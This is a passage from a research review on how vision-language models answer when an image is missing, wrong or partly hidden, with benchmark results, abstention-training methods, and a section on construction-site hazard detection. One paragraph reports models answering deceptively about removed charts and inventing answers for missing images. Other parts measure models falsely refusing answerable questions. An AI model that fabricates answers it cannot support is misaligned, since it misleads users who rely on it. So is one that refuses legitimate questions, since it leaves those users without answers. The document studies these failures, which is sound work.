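| Extinguishers : gas cylinders in training | Lowest loss without looking | Lowest loss with the picture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 1.00 bit | 0 | 1.00 bit |
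| 90 : 10 | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| 99 : 1 | 0.08 bits | 0 | 0.08 bits |

In the last row, a model that ignores every picture and always gives "extinguisher" a probability of 99% has an average loss only 0.08 bits above the minimum. If a door frame hid everything that distinguishes the two objects, the gap would be zero because the picture would not help tell them apart. Training therefore puts the least pressure on a model to use the picture when the answer is predictable without it or the evidence is hidden.

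Even when the gap is small, though, a model that uses the pictures has the lower loss. The second part of the account doesn't depend on the size of the gap. If every training question comes with a matching picture, the loss doesn't measure what the model does when the picture is missing or wrong. A model could therefore read every picture perfectly and still answer when it has none. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it answers as if it had been given the most likely picture for the question. Pictures tend to be collected because they show something noteworthy, which would explain the skew towards disease, but this part of the account is an assumption they didn't test.

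OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 during training for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, including when a question referred to an unavailable image, according to the company's safety report, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On questions about charts with the charts removed, GPT-5's reasoning version answered deceptively 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the earlier o3. Asadi and colleagues still found high mirage rates for GPT-5 on their own questions. The training may not have carried over to every kind of picture, but the two studies also judged the answers differently.

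The improvement was also fragile. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was at first more willing than earlier models to invent answers when images were missing. This was partly because the model prioritized strict requirements in some prompts, such as "Only output an integer", over declining to answer. A program that accepts only a number or a fixed list of labels may therefore need an explicit option for a missing image.

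### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues also developed a remedy called TIDE, which has two stages. The first trains the projector to match each question with its own picture out of five candidates. The second trains the language model on four versions of every question: with the right picture, a blank picture, a wrong picture of the same kind, and a picture of another kind. The model is trained to answer the first version correctly and refuse the other three. For a question about a chest X-ray, the wrong pictures might be another patient's X-ray and a scanned invoice.

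TIDE was applied to ten models, some of them more than once with different random seeds, and each was tested on 1,000 new questions. GPT-5.5 judged the responses using captions of the pictures. The models gave mirages on 45.0% to 88.2% of the questions with blank or wrong pictures before training, and on 2.9% to 18.1% afterwards. In a check against human labels, GPT-5.5 found a mirage rate of 39% where people found 25%, so the true rates are probably lower.

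The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, show where the remaining errors are:

| | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on blank pictures | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages on wrong pictures of another kind | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages on wrong pictures of the same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Failure to answer with the right picture | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A blank picture is easy to recognise without reading the question, but a wrong picture of the right kind is much harder to detect. Even the two people who labelled the responses disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 for blank pictures. Sometimes nobody can detect the mistake from the picture alone. If someone attaches another patient's chest X-ray and asks whether the lungs are clear, the X-ray may show whether they are, but for the wrong patient. The hospital has to check its records to catch that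 mistake.

The last row of the table shows the method's drawback, false abstention, which means failing to answer when the picture is the right one. It ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four Qwen runs, which differed only in their random seed, and reached 44.3% in one run of another model, InternVL3-8B. False abstention tended to be highest in the runs with the fewest mirages. Developers can adjust this balance after training by making refusals less likely. In one Qwen run, this cut false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised mirages from 6.0% to 10.3%.

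Further experiments with the same model mostly support the second part of the account, about missing training examples. When the researchers trained it only on questions with the right pictures, its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%, while its accuracy with those pictures also rose, from 49.0% to 56.2%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about the right pictures left the mirage rate at 77.3%, so it also needed training on blank and wrong pictures. The second stage of TIDE alone brought the rate to 6.1%, almost the same as both stages together, which suggests that the first stage contributed little.

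Another approach is to check the picture before releasing an answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) used CLIP to measure how well the patches of a picture match the question at successive layers of the network. Across 14 models, this check lowered mirage rates from between 57.3% and 75.0% to 7.5%. Ahmed and colleagues found that two similar detectors could match TIDE's mirage rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. However, when given the right picture, the model answered only 38–40% of questions correctly with these detectors, compared with 45% after TIDE, because a detector can only withhold answers, not improve them.

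TIDE also affected answers when the model had the correct picture but it was hard to read. As the researchers blurred these pictures, the trained Qwen model's abstention rate rose from 29% to 63%, although TIDE's training examples had not included deliberately blurred pictures. Some of those abstentions were probably justified, because a badly blurred picture may not show enough to answer the question.

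## Recognising when an image leaves the question open

A blank picture leaves every question about it open, but an ordinary photograph has enough information to answer some questions and not others. The workshop photograph shows that something red stands behind the door frame, but not whether there is a second cylinder beside it. To decline only the questions that the photograph leaves open, a model has to tell the two kinds apart. Whether a question is open depends on what the photograph shows, not on how hard the question is for the model.

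### What the possible scenes agree on

The idea that an image supports a claim has a formal version in WorldScope, the tabletop benchmark by Wang and colleagues. They write S for the available images and Ω(S) for the set of all complete scenes compatible with them. Any claim then has one of three statuses:

- It is true if it holds in every scene in Ω(S).
- It is false if it holds in none of them.
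- It is undetermined if it holds in some and fails in others.

In the earlier example of a table with two visible objects of the same kind, say mugs, and a hidden area, "at least two" is true, "exactly two" is undetermined and "exactly one" is false. The best reply to "How many mugs are there?" is therefore "at least two", because it is the strongest claim that is true in every scene consistent with the image. "I can't tell" would be safe, but it would leave out the two mugs that are visible.

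WorldScope's software calculates an interval for each count. The lower end is the number of different objects clearly visible in at least one image, so a mug that appears in three images counts once. The upper end is the same number if no hidden area could contain another such object. Otherwise, it stays open. The software checks whether an object of the right size would fit in the hidden area without overlapping anything visible or sticking out over the edge of the table. A narrow hidden strip could contain a pen but not a laptop, so one image can settle the number of laptops but not the number of pens.

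Adding another image can only remove scenes from Ω(S). A photograph from the far side might show that the hidden area is empty, which would make "exactly two" true, but a second copy of the first photograph would remove no scenes.

### Training on scenes that look the same

Wang and colleagues also built 4,800 groups of three scenes. The scenes in a group look identical from one camera but have different hidden contents, such as no bottles, one bottle or two. If a question has different answers in two of the scenes, it can't be answered from the shared image alone. The same answer in all three wouldn't prove that the image is enough to answer the question, because another scene that looks the same might have a different answer.

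The researchers used the matched scenes only to train WorldFlow, a model built on Qwen3.5-9B, to identify which scenes each additional view rules out. WorldFlow also has components that track objects across images and estimate how much of the table the images cover. The researchers tested it on 5,000 questions, such as whether a claim is settled, what the strongest supported claim is, and which extra view would settle a claim.

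| Model | Rooms used in training | New rooms | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldFlow | 85.20% | 50.43% | 64.34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B trained on questions and answers alone | 45.25% | 35.60% | 39.46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B without this training | 17.20% | 13.63% | 15.06% |

(The 17.20% is worked out from the other two figures in its row.)

WorldFlow beat the model trained only on questions and answers by 25 points overall, with a lead of 40 points in familiar rooms and 15 in new ones. The result in new rooms is better evidence of whether it learned a general skill. Without the matched scenes, WorldFlow scored 45.97% in new rooms, about 4.5 points lower than with them. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of that difference could be chance.

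The best general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 37.44% of all questions correctly, compared with 33.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 24.34% for Claude Opus 5. Strict scoring lowers these figures, as it does on Common-O, but not the scores on questions that ask a model to judge the status of a claim. On those questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 33.2% and Claude Opus 5 30.8%. Guessing among the three statuses would score about a third. Some of the models' errors may be disagreements about conventions. For example, WorldScope ignores fragments too small to count reliably, and a model not trained on WorldScope has had no chance to learn that convention from examples.

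### Hidden objects in rendered rooms

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked simpler questions than WorldScope's, using a benchmark called SpatialUncertain. They generated 240 indoor scenes and placed an occluder between the camera and a target object. They rendered each view with and without the occluder and compared the target's pixel counts to get its visible fraction. They counted the target as fully hidden if less than 5% of it was visible. The questions asked whether the target was visible, where it was relative to another object, which of two objects was nearer and which was larger. When the target was fully hidden, only the visibility question could be answered, and the correct response to the others was "Cannot determine". For partly hidden targets, the researchers kept only the questions that human reviewers could answer reliably from the picture.

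Every question offered "Cannot determine" as an option, and the prompt told models to choose it if the evidence was insufficient. These are the results for five of the eight models:

| Model | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% | 14% |
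| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% | 1% |

The last column is calculated from the published share of each model's abstentions that were correct. GPT-4o's high score is less impressive given that it also declined a quarter of the questions that could be answered from the picture. Gemini 3 Flash was more selective about when to decline. GPT-5-mini had the highest accuracy on answerable questions but almost never declined, and choosing options at random would have produced more correct abstentions (23.3%).

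Models did well on SpatialUncertain when asked directly whether the target was visible, but they could report that an object was hidden and still answer a question about its position. They abstained only slightly more often as less of the object was visible. A failure to recognise occlusion therefore doesn't explain these results, although many models on O-Bench did deny that a partly covered object was occluded.

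In a control test on a sample of 150 unanswerable questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 56% when it had the picture and 49% when it had only the text. The difference is within the margin of error, so a picture in which the target was hidden made the model little or no more cautious than having no picture.

### What a cautionary prompt costs

Zhang and colleagues tried to make models more cautious with a prompt that told them to check whether the visible evidence was sufficient and whether the viewpoint could mislead, and to choose "Cannot determine" if either check failed. GPT-5-mini's correct abstentions rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. If every question counts equally, the prompt improves GPT-5-mini's overall score only when more than about a third of the questions are unanswerable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained 3.3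 points in correct abstentions and lost 6.4 in accuracy on answerable questions, the threshold is about two thirds. Part of the loss in accuracy may come from the viewpoint check, which has little to do with hidden objects.

A warning can reduce accuracy much less when the original prompt doesn't mention abstention. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, altered exam questions and long documents so that about half of their 2,079 items had no supported answer. On the exam questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 1.2% of the unanswerable ones under the standard prompt. With an added clause stating consequences for wrong answers, it declined 41.7%, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 60.7% to 59.7%. GPT-5's rate of declining rose from 4.9% to 37.2%, and its accuracy fell by 6.5 points. The models evidently declined so rarely under the standard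 prompt in large part because of how the researchers had worded the task.

The clause worked least well on missing visual content. With the clause and step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 declined 78.5% of questions that the researchers had rewritten to ask for something unavailable, 43.3% of questions with a blurred, darkened or obstructed image, and 26.2% of those with a partly masked or cropped image. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that models decline when a question is plainly flawed, but try to recover an answer from what remains of a damaged picture. A photograph with a door frame across the relevant area is much more like the damaged pictures than the flawed questions.

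In another test, a second copy of the model reviewed each answer and overruled it if the evidence was lacking. With Sonnet 4.5, this raised correct abstention on the exam questions to 82.9% even without the warning, but accuracy on answerable questions dropped to 38.2%.

A model can refuse more often without getting better at recognising missing evidence. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, put 900 unanswerable questions to three open models with differently worded instructions. One instruction was to refuse if the image lacked evidence. Another, vaguer instruction was to refuse requests that "should not be answered". The vaguer one raised InternVL3-2B's refusal rate by 41 points, compared with 27 for the one about evidence. For the two larger models, the instruction about evidence had the greater effect when it came before the question.

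Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it also changed refusals, lowering them by about 8 points in both InternVL models and raising them by 15 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A third of the questions were subjective or philosophical, so these figures may not carry over to hidden objects. The difference between models is still a good reason to test a cautionary prompt on the model it will be used with.

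### Asking whether the photograph is enough

SpatialUncertain's pictures are synthetic, and its answer options remind the model that it can decline. People who ask about their own photographs usually give no such reminder. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested this situation with VAD-R, a set of 1,852 questions about unedited photographs. Half the questions are unanswerable. In 44% of those the relevant content is occluded or otherwise not visible, in 11% it is outside the frame, and in 52% it is too small or unclear. (Some have more than one cause.)

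For 300 of the questions, He and Chen asked each model the question itself and, separately, whether a viewer could answer it reliably from the image alone.

| Model | Declined unanswerable questions when asked directly | Judged unanswerable questions unanswerable | Judged answerable questions answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 38.4% |
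| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 86.0% |

Claude rejected 98.7% of the unanswerable questions, but it also rejected most of the answerable ones, so the figure overstates how well it can tell them apart. The gap between recognising an unanswerable question and declining to answer it is clearest in GPT-5.4-mini. When asked whether the photograph could settle each question, it judged about nine in ten of each kind correctly, yet when asked the questions directly, it answered almost nine in ten of the unanswerable ones. Qwen3.6-27B's result may be inflated, since He and Chen had used the same model to select the unanswerable questions.

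Counting was the hardest area. When asked directly, none of the untrained models declined more than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions. The question "How many are there?" seems to prompt models to give a number even when part of the group is out of sight.

He and Chen found a signal inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They took the model's internal vectors just before it began its answer and scored them along a single direction, learned from other examples. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the score ranked them correctly about 90% of the time, even when nobody had asked the model whether the image was sufficient. A classifier given only the question's text did no better than chance, so the wording alone didn't reveal which questions were answerable. As with the miscounted chicken legs, this doesn't prove that the model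 uses the signal.

A user who asks "Can you tell from this photograph whether there is a second cylinder?" before asking how many there are should catch many unsupported answers, but also get some needless refusals.

### Why low confidence is a different matter

Discarding answers below a confidence threshold doesn't reliably remove those the image leaves open, because the confidence a model reports describes the model's state rather than the evidence in the image. A model may report low confidence in its count of the clamps on a crowded rack, even though they all hang in full view and the photograph settles the number. It may also report very high confidence that the red cylinder is a fire extinguisher, because workshops usually have one, even though the photograph leaves this open. A better model would report more confidence about the clamps, but no improvement to the model would settle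 what the cylinder is, because the missing evidence isn't in the picture.

Calibration doesn't remove the difference. A calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy averaged over many answers, so it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. If such a model reports 90% confidence that a partly hidden object is a fire extinguisher in each of ten workshop photographs, it will be wrong in about one of them, and the photographs may not show which.

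The signals researchers have tried are often weak even as measures of error. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. On the exam questions, its ratings were uniformly high whether or not the question had an answer, and even the best threshold identified only 5.5% of the unanswerable ones. On documents, the same method identified 76.6% of the unanswerable questions. They also sampled ten answers to each question and counted the model as declining if no answer had a majority. On the exam questions, this separated answerable from unanswerable questions slightly worse than chance. This may be because a model that relies on a strong prior can make the same guess ten times.

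*VL-Calibration* (2026) tries to make stated confidence more informative by training a model to give one score for what it saw and another for its reasoning. It combines them with the harmonic mean:

**overall confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning ÷ (visual + reasoning)**

A visual score of 0.2 and a reasoning score of 0.9 give a combined score of 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.55. Sound reasoning therefore can't make up for a poor view, which is right when the gauge is hidden.

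It is difficult to get a visual confidence score that reflects the view. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the written account of the image and the reasoning that precede the scores, and measured how much the scores changed. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the distribution of visual scores stayed nearly the same in roughly 64–73% of cases before VL-Calibration's training and 70–79% after it. The training made the scores slightly less dependent on what the model wrote about the image.

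*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) identifies a group of wrong answers that hardly depend on the image, yet which the model gives with more confidence than usual. A confidence threshold would miss these errors altogether, but checking whether an answer changes when the image does can reveal them.

### Training models to decline selectively

Despite the trade-off between declining unanswerable questions and answering the rest correctly, training can improve both. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SpatialUncertain examples and tested it on new scenes. It declined 94.7% of unanswerable questions about hidden objects, up from 69.3%, and its accuracy on answerable ones rose from 53.1% to 74.6%. But the same generator produced the training and test scenes, so the model may partly have learned what a fully hidden target looks like in these renderings.

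He and Chen trained models to begin each response with a one-letter decision, answerable or unanswerable. A second part of the training made the explanation and answer follow from that letter. The share of VAD-R questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B rightly chose to answer or decline rose from 59% to 89%, and the 3-billion-parameter version went from 57% to 86%. This measure counts any attempt at an answerable question as correct, even if the answer is wrong. On two other benchmarks of unanswerable questions, the smaller model scored only 57% and 55%, where random guessing would score about 50%. It had learned to recognise the kind of missing evidence found in VAD-R much better than unanswerable questions in general.

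Suresh and colleagues found a different weakness in models trained to refuse unanswerable questions. Two training methods raised refusals to between 84% and 95%, and none of the trained models refused a simple request to describe a picture. But in the worst case, a third of the responses combined a refusal with an attempted answer. Someone who reads "I can't see the gauge, but it appears to be in the green" may well remember only the attempted answer.

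Developers can also leave the model alone and set the balance from outside. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, does this for multiple-choice questions in three steps:

1. A small classifier reads the model's scores for the first word of its answer and estimates whether the question is answerable.
2. The developer decides what share of correct answers it is acceptable to lose, and software finds the strictest threshold that stays within that limit on a separate set of questions.
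3. If a new question scores below the threshold, software replaces the model's answer with "none of the above".

On 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave these results:

| Threshold | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model alone) | 54.63% | 0 |
| No losses allowed | 61.94% | 0 |
| Losses of up to 0.5% allowed | 74.05% | 8 |
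| Classifier's default | 92.16% | 298 |

Moving from the third row of the table to the last catches about 900 more unanswerable questions but loses 290 more correct answers. The questions follow the design of MM-UPD, a benchmark that makes questions unanswerable by, for example, removing the right option or pairing a question with the wrong picture. He and Chen found that a classifier could tell MM-UPD's answerable and unanswerable questions apart 90% of the time from the text alone. When an object is hidden in a photograph, the wording of the question contains no such clues, so the same threshold would probably do worse.

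### A second viewpoint

A model that declines to answer avoids being wrong, but it needs new evidence to answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues used a different part of SpatialUncertain to measure how much a second view helps. In this part, both objects are visible, but perspective makes their relative size misleading. They moved the camera towards the smaller of two similar objects, such as paintings, until it looked larger, then asked which was really larger.

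Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the physically correct answer 25% of the time when it had only the misleading view. Adding a view from roughly equal distances raised this to 51%. Adding a depth map of the original view instead raised it only to 33%, and increased the share of answers that followed the misleading appearance from 57% to 65%. The researchers chose the helpful view, so a second photograph from an arbitrary spot might help less. The fine-tuned Qwen model, which had only the misleading view, stopped following appearances, but it declined to answer 86.2% of the time and answered correctly only 13.8% of the time. The Qwen percentages fit a test of only 29 questions.

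Models were better at choosing a useful view than at realising they needed one. When asked to pick the most informative of five views, GPT-5.4 was right 70.9% of the time. In a two-stage version, it could answer from a misleading view or decline and then choose another. It succeeded in only 28.5% of cases, mainly because it declined just 16.7% of the time. When it did decline, it chose the right view about three times in four.

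## Hazard judgements on construction sites

Cameras on a building site can record far more than a safety inspector has time to look at, so researchers have begun testing VLMs as a first check. Some safety checks depend more on hidden content than others. A hard hat is usually in view, but gloves and harness straps are often hidden behind a worker's body or load. Checking whether a worker is within an excavator's reach means judging the distance between them, and both may be fully visible. If the excavator blocks the view, the picture can't show whether anyone is standing behind it.

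Most of the research concerns equipment and distances. Even there, models often let the setting outweigh what the picture shows.

### The same worker, near and far

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, investigated why VLMs raise so many false alarms about excavators hitting workers. The study used edited photographs, made in four steps:

1. Software removed every worker from a site photograph and filled in the gaps.
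2. It pasted one worker back close to the excavator. This scene counted as hazardous.
3. It pasted the same worker far from the excavator, on roughly the same strip of ground. This scene counted as safe.
4. Zhou checked the results by hand and rejected pairs with, for example, a tiny or partly cut-off worker.

This left 355 pairs. The photographs with no workers served as a control. Zhou asked two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, whether the visible worker was inside the excavator's operating zone or close enough to be hit. The models had to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE".

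### Why a distant worker counts as endangered

Zhou describes each model's answer with a score:

**S = b + Δr + ε**

S is the log odds of "HAZARD" against "SAFE", so the model answers "HAZARD" when S is above zero. The variable r is 0 when the worker is far away and 1 when the worker is near. That makes b the average score of the far scenes and Δ the average increase in S when the worker moves close. The term ε covers everything particular to one picture.

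For Qwen, b is 0.68 and Δ is 0.62. The average far scene scores 0.68, which is a 66% probability of "HAZARD", and the average near scene scores 1.30, or 79%. Moving the worker away lowers the average score, but it stays above zero because b is too high. If b were −0.31, the same Δ would put the average far scene at −0.31 and the average near scene at 0.31, both on the correct side of zero. InternVL's b is 8.03 and its Δ is only 1.03, so the effect of distance is far too small to change its answer.

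| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, no worker | −0.79 | 4.77 |
| Average score, worker far away | 0.68 | 8.03 |
| Average score, worker near | 1.30 | 9.06 |
| Flagged, no worker | 11% | 100% |
| Flagged, worker far away | 74% | 100% |
| Flagged, worker near | 85% | 100% |

Zhou measured distance in the two-dimensional image, so some of the "far" workers may have been within the excavator's reach. That can't explain most of the false alarms, because Qwen still flagged 66% of the quarter of scenes where the worker was farthest away, at a distance of at least 3.5 times the excavator's apparent size.

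Zhou attributes the high b to co-occurrence, because adding a distant worker raised the score 2.4 times as much as moving that worker close did in Qwen, and 3.2 times as much in InternVL. The ratio alone is weak evidence of a fault. Nobody can be hit if no worker is present, so even a model that applied the odds rule correctly should raise its estimate sharply when one appears. The stronger evidence is that the estimate barely falls when the worker is far away.

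A developer could cancel a high b by raising the threshold for an alert, but no single threshold can separate near scenes from far ones well, because their scores overlap heavily. If ε follows a bell curve, Qwen's percentages imply that ε typically varies by a little over 1 from picture to picture, about twice the effect of moving the worker.

### Distance information inside the models

Zhou trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to find out whether the activations encoded the distance, then tested the classifiers on scenes left out of training. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen near scene higher than a randomly chosen far one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

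| | AUROC of the model's own score | AUROC of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.63 | 0.91 |

Both models therefore held more information about the worker's position than their answers used, much like the models that miscounted a chicken's legs. InternVL held more of this information than Qwen but gave worse answers. Zhou concludes that the false alarms come mainly from how the models decide, and that better vision is unlikely to fix them.

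The evidence for this is strong in the edited scenes but less certain in ordinary photographs. Zhou also tested Qwen on 140 unedited photographs, each showing a worker and an excavator. Human annotators had judged that the worker was inside the operating radius in 70 of them. Qwen flagged 65 of these, but it also flagged 62 of the 70 safe ones. The classifier from the edited scenes scored 0.52 on these photographs, almost the same as guessing. Crowds and unfamiliar camera angles may have caused the classifier to fail, but without a working classifier there is no direct evidence that Qwen had worked out the distances, so poor spatial perception may be part of the problem.

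The study also provides little evidence about how well models infer hidden objects. Zhou required the worker to be fully visible, so the edited pairs show context overriding visible evidence.

### Attempts to correct the answers

Zhou then looked for a part of the network that caused the false alarms. The relevant measures are sensitivity, the share of hazardous scenes the model flags, and specificity, the share of safe scenes it clears.

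Turning off eight attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the input, raised Qwen's specificity by 15 points but lowered its sensitivity by 10. Raising the alert threshold would have had the same effect. Turning off a more carefully chosen set of heads lowered specificity. Turning off single neurons, in 101 tests, changed specificity by about 5 points at most. Pushing the model's internal state away from the pattern typical of false alarms changed it by 0.3 points.

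One method worked better than changing the threshold. The classifier estimated from Qwen's activations whether the worker was far away, and software shifted the model's internal state towards "SAFE" only if the worker probably was. Without any correction, specificity was 0.22 and sensitivity was 0.86. With the stronger of two published settings, specificity rose to 0.58 and sensitivity fell to 0.78. Raising the threshold until sensitivity fell to the same level gave a specificity of only 0.36. The classifier-based method did not change any of InternVL's answers.

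Using the classifier's prediction directly worked better still. The average of its sensitivity and specificity was 0.75 for Qwen, compared with 0.68 for the corrected model. A separate distance check therefore looks more promising than adjusting the VLM's judgement, but it would have to work on ordinary site photographs, where this classifier failed.

### False alarms in site benchmarks

Zhou's photographs came from ConstructionSite 10k, a collection of 10,013 site pictures annotated for four safety rules, which cover protective equipment, harnesses for work at height, edge protection and the excavator's operating radius. Chen and Zou (2025) built the collection and reported in *Are Large Pre-Trained Vision Language Models Effective Construction Safety Inspectors?* that general-purpose VLMs had high recall (sensitivity) but low precision (the share of alerts that are correct). Civil engineering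 students who took the same test had high precision but missed more violations.

Precision depends heavily on how common violations are. The collection has 70 violations of the excavator rule and 654 photographs that show a worker and an excavator but no violation. If Qwen checked all of these and flagged them at the same rates as in Zhou's test of 140 photographs, it would raise 65 correct alerts and about 580 false ones, a precision of 10%. Flagging every photograph would give almost the same precision.

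Some early tests couldn't reveal this problem. *Using Vision Language Models for Safety Hazard Identification in Construction* (Adil, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported a BERTScore of 0.906 for GPT-4o on 1,100 site images. BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A report that a guardrail is missing can score well against a report that it is sound, because most of the words match.

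Not every model errs towards false alarms. In *SafeBuild-Bench*, Cui, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,114 cases from real inspection records and asked them to describe the hazard or confirm that there was none. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its judgements of whether the model had identified the hazard correctly matched those of human reviewers in roughly nine cases out of ten.

Kimi-K2.5, a very large open model, failed badly in 27% of cases. In about half of these failures it described a plausible hazard that didn't meet the experts' criteria, and in almost a third it reported a hazard in a safe scene. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B failed in 44% of cases. In 71% of its failures it missed a hazard, often making a bland statement that the site looked safe. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results on safe scenes separately.

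These failure rates are probably higher than they would be on routine footage, because Cui and colleagues were looking for rare and difficult hazards among more than 100,000 repetitive records. They chose pictures partly by how uncertain a small VLM's output was.

### Checking more than once

A monitoring system can also check its own reports before sending them. *Toward Trustworthy Construction Safety Hazard Detection with Visual-Language Models* (Orooje, Re Cecconi and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this with GPT-4V, an older model, on 260 site images with 421 annotated hazards.

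| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 45.1% | 65.8% |
| Prompt that asks for visible evidence | 61.2% | 70.3% |
| The same evidence prompt, majority of five runs | 67.4% | 72.4% |
| Simple prompt, then a check of each claim | 75.8% | 70.6% |
| Five similar, labelled photographs added | 95.0% | 89.8% |
| Similar photographs and a checklist of conditions | 98.7% | 89.9% |

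Running the evidence prompt five times improved precision by only 6 points. Checking each claim against the picture removed more false alarms. With this check, recall also rose above the simple prompt's 65.8%, which is unexplained because the checker could delete hazards but not add any.

Adding labelled photographs helped most. They came from the same three collections as the test images, so they may have taught the model how the annotators applied their categories as well as what hazards look like. Orooje and colleagues removed near-duplicates and made sure that no scene appeared in both the added photographs and the test images, so the model is unlikely to have simply copied labels from matching pictures. It is still uncertain how much of the gain would carry over to a new site.

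Sriram, Mokaria and Singh (2026), in *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification*, designed repeated checks for protective equipment in video. An object detector first marks workers, hard hats, vests and gloves. Qwen3-VL-8B then makes three passes:

1. It watches the raw video and writes inspection notes, without seeing the detector's results.
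2. It reviews the video again with the detector's results, but without the notes.
3. It compares both accounts with the detector's confidence scores and labels each item as present, absent or unclear.

Sriram and colleagues report about 12% higher precision than with a single pass, with the largest gains on items such as gloves and eye protection. The three researchers judged their own system's alerts on the 12 videos they had used to develop it, and they didn't measure recall. Keeping the notes apart stops the model from copying one review into the other, but the same model produces both reviews, so both can still contain the same mistake.

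The system tracks each worker over a period, so a glove briefly hidden behind a block doesn't trigger an alert. But if the glove stays out of view for the whole period, the rule treats it as missing, even though the picture supports only "unclear". The model can use that label in the third pass, but Sriram and colleagues don't report how often it did so correctly.

### When something blocks the view

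Site benchmarks rarely measure the effect of occlusion separately. One reason, according to Sahraoui (2025) in *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, is a shortage of annotated examples of partly hidden objects. Orooje and colleagues did make a small comparison. They hand-tagged the images in which something partly covered the area relevant to a hazard, and tested their full system on those images.

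| | Images | Precision | Recall | Reported hazards without visible support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blur, darkness or occlusion | 154 | 96.1% | 93.5% | 3.0% |
| Hazard area partly covered | 51 | 91.9% | 80.6% | 5.9% |

The share of hazards the system missed rose from 6.5% to 19.4%, while invented hazards increased much less in absolute terms. This would be expected, because the checklist requires visible signs of all three of unsafe behaviour, an unsafe physical condition and a failure of site controls before the system reports a hazard, so covering any one of them can suppress the alert. A plain VLM might well invent more hazards and miss fewer, but the comparison doesn't include one.

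The two groups also contain different photographs, and some in the partly covered group are dark or blurred. Zhou's editing method could provide a cleaner test by pasting the same worker behind a stack of materials, at the same distance from the excavator, and varying only how much of the worker is visible.

Neither the comparison nor most site benchmarks can measure whether a model misses completely hidden hazards, because annotators label only what they can see in the photograph. If a worker is crouching out of sight behind the excavator, the annotators will probably label the scene safe, and a model that answers "SAFE" will be marked correct.

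### Weighing the two errors

If a system misses a worker in an excavator's path, the worker could be killed, whereas dismissing a false alarm may take a few seconds. This favours sensitive systems, unless they raise so many false alarms that staff stop reading the alerts. Human inspection also misses hazards. Sahraoui cites estimates that up to 57% of hazards on construction sites go unrecognised, so a system that misses some could still be useful if people act on what it finds.

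Zhou's results make it possible to put numbers on the choice. Suppose a camera records 1,000 scenes with a worker and an excavator, and the worker is in danger in 100 of them. At the rates measured on the edited pairs:

| | Dangerous scenes flagged | Dangerous scenes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen without correction | 86 | 14 | 705 |
| Qwen with the distance-based correction | 78 | 22 | 383 |

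The correction prevents about 40 false alarms for every extra dangerous scene it misses. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does and on what happens after an alert. A system that can stop the excavator automatically would be unusable with 705 false alarms. But if a supervisor reviews the pictures at the end of the day, missing eight more dangerous scenes may be worse than having more false alarms to check.

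When the view is blocked, a model needs an answer other than "hazard" or "safe". Orooje and colleagues recommend marking pictures that are too dark, blurred or obstructed as insufficient, then sending them to a person or retaking them. Zhou's prompt allows only "HAZARD" or "SAFE" and covers only the visible worker. When nobody is in view, "SAFE" is the correct answer to that prompt, but a site manager could easily take it to mean that nobody is behind the machine.

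## Hidden road users and driving

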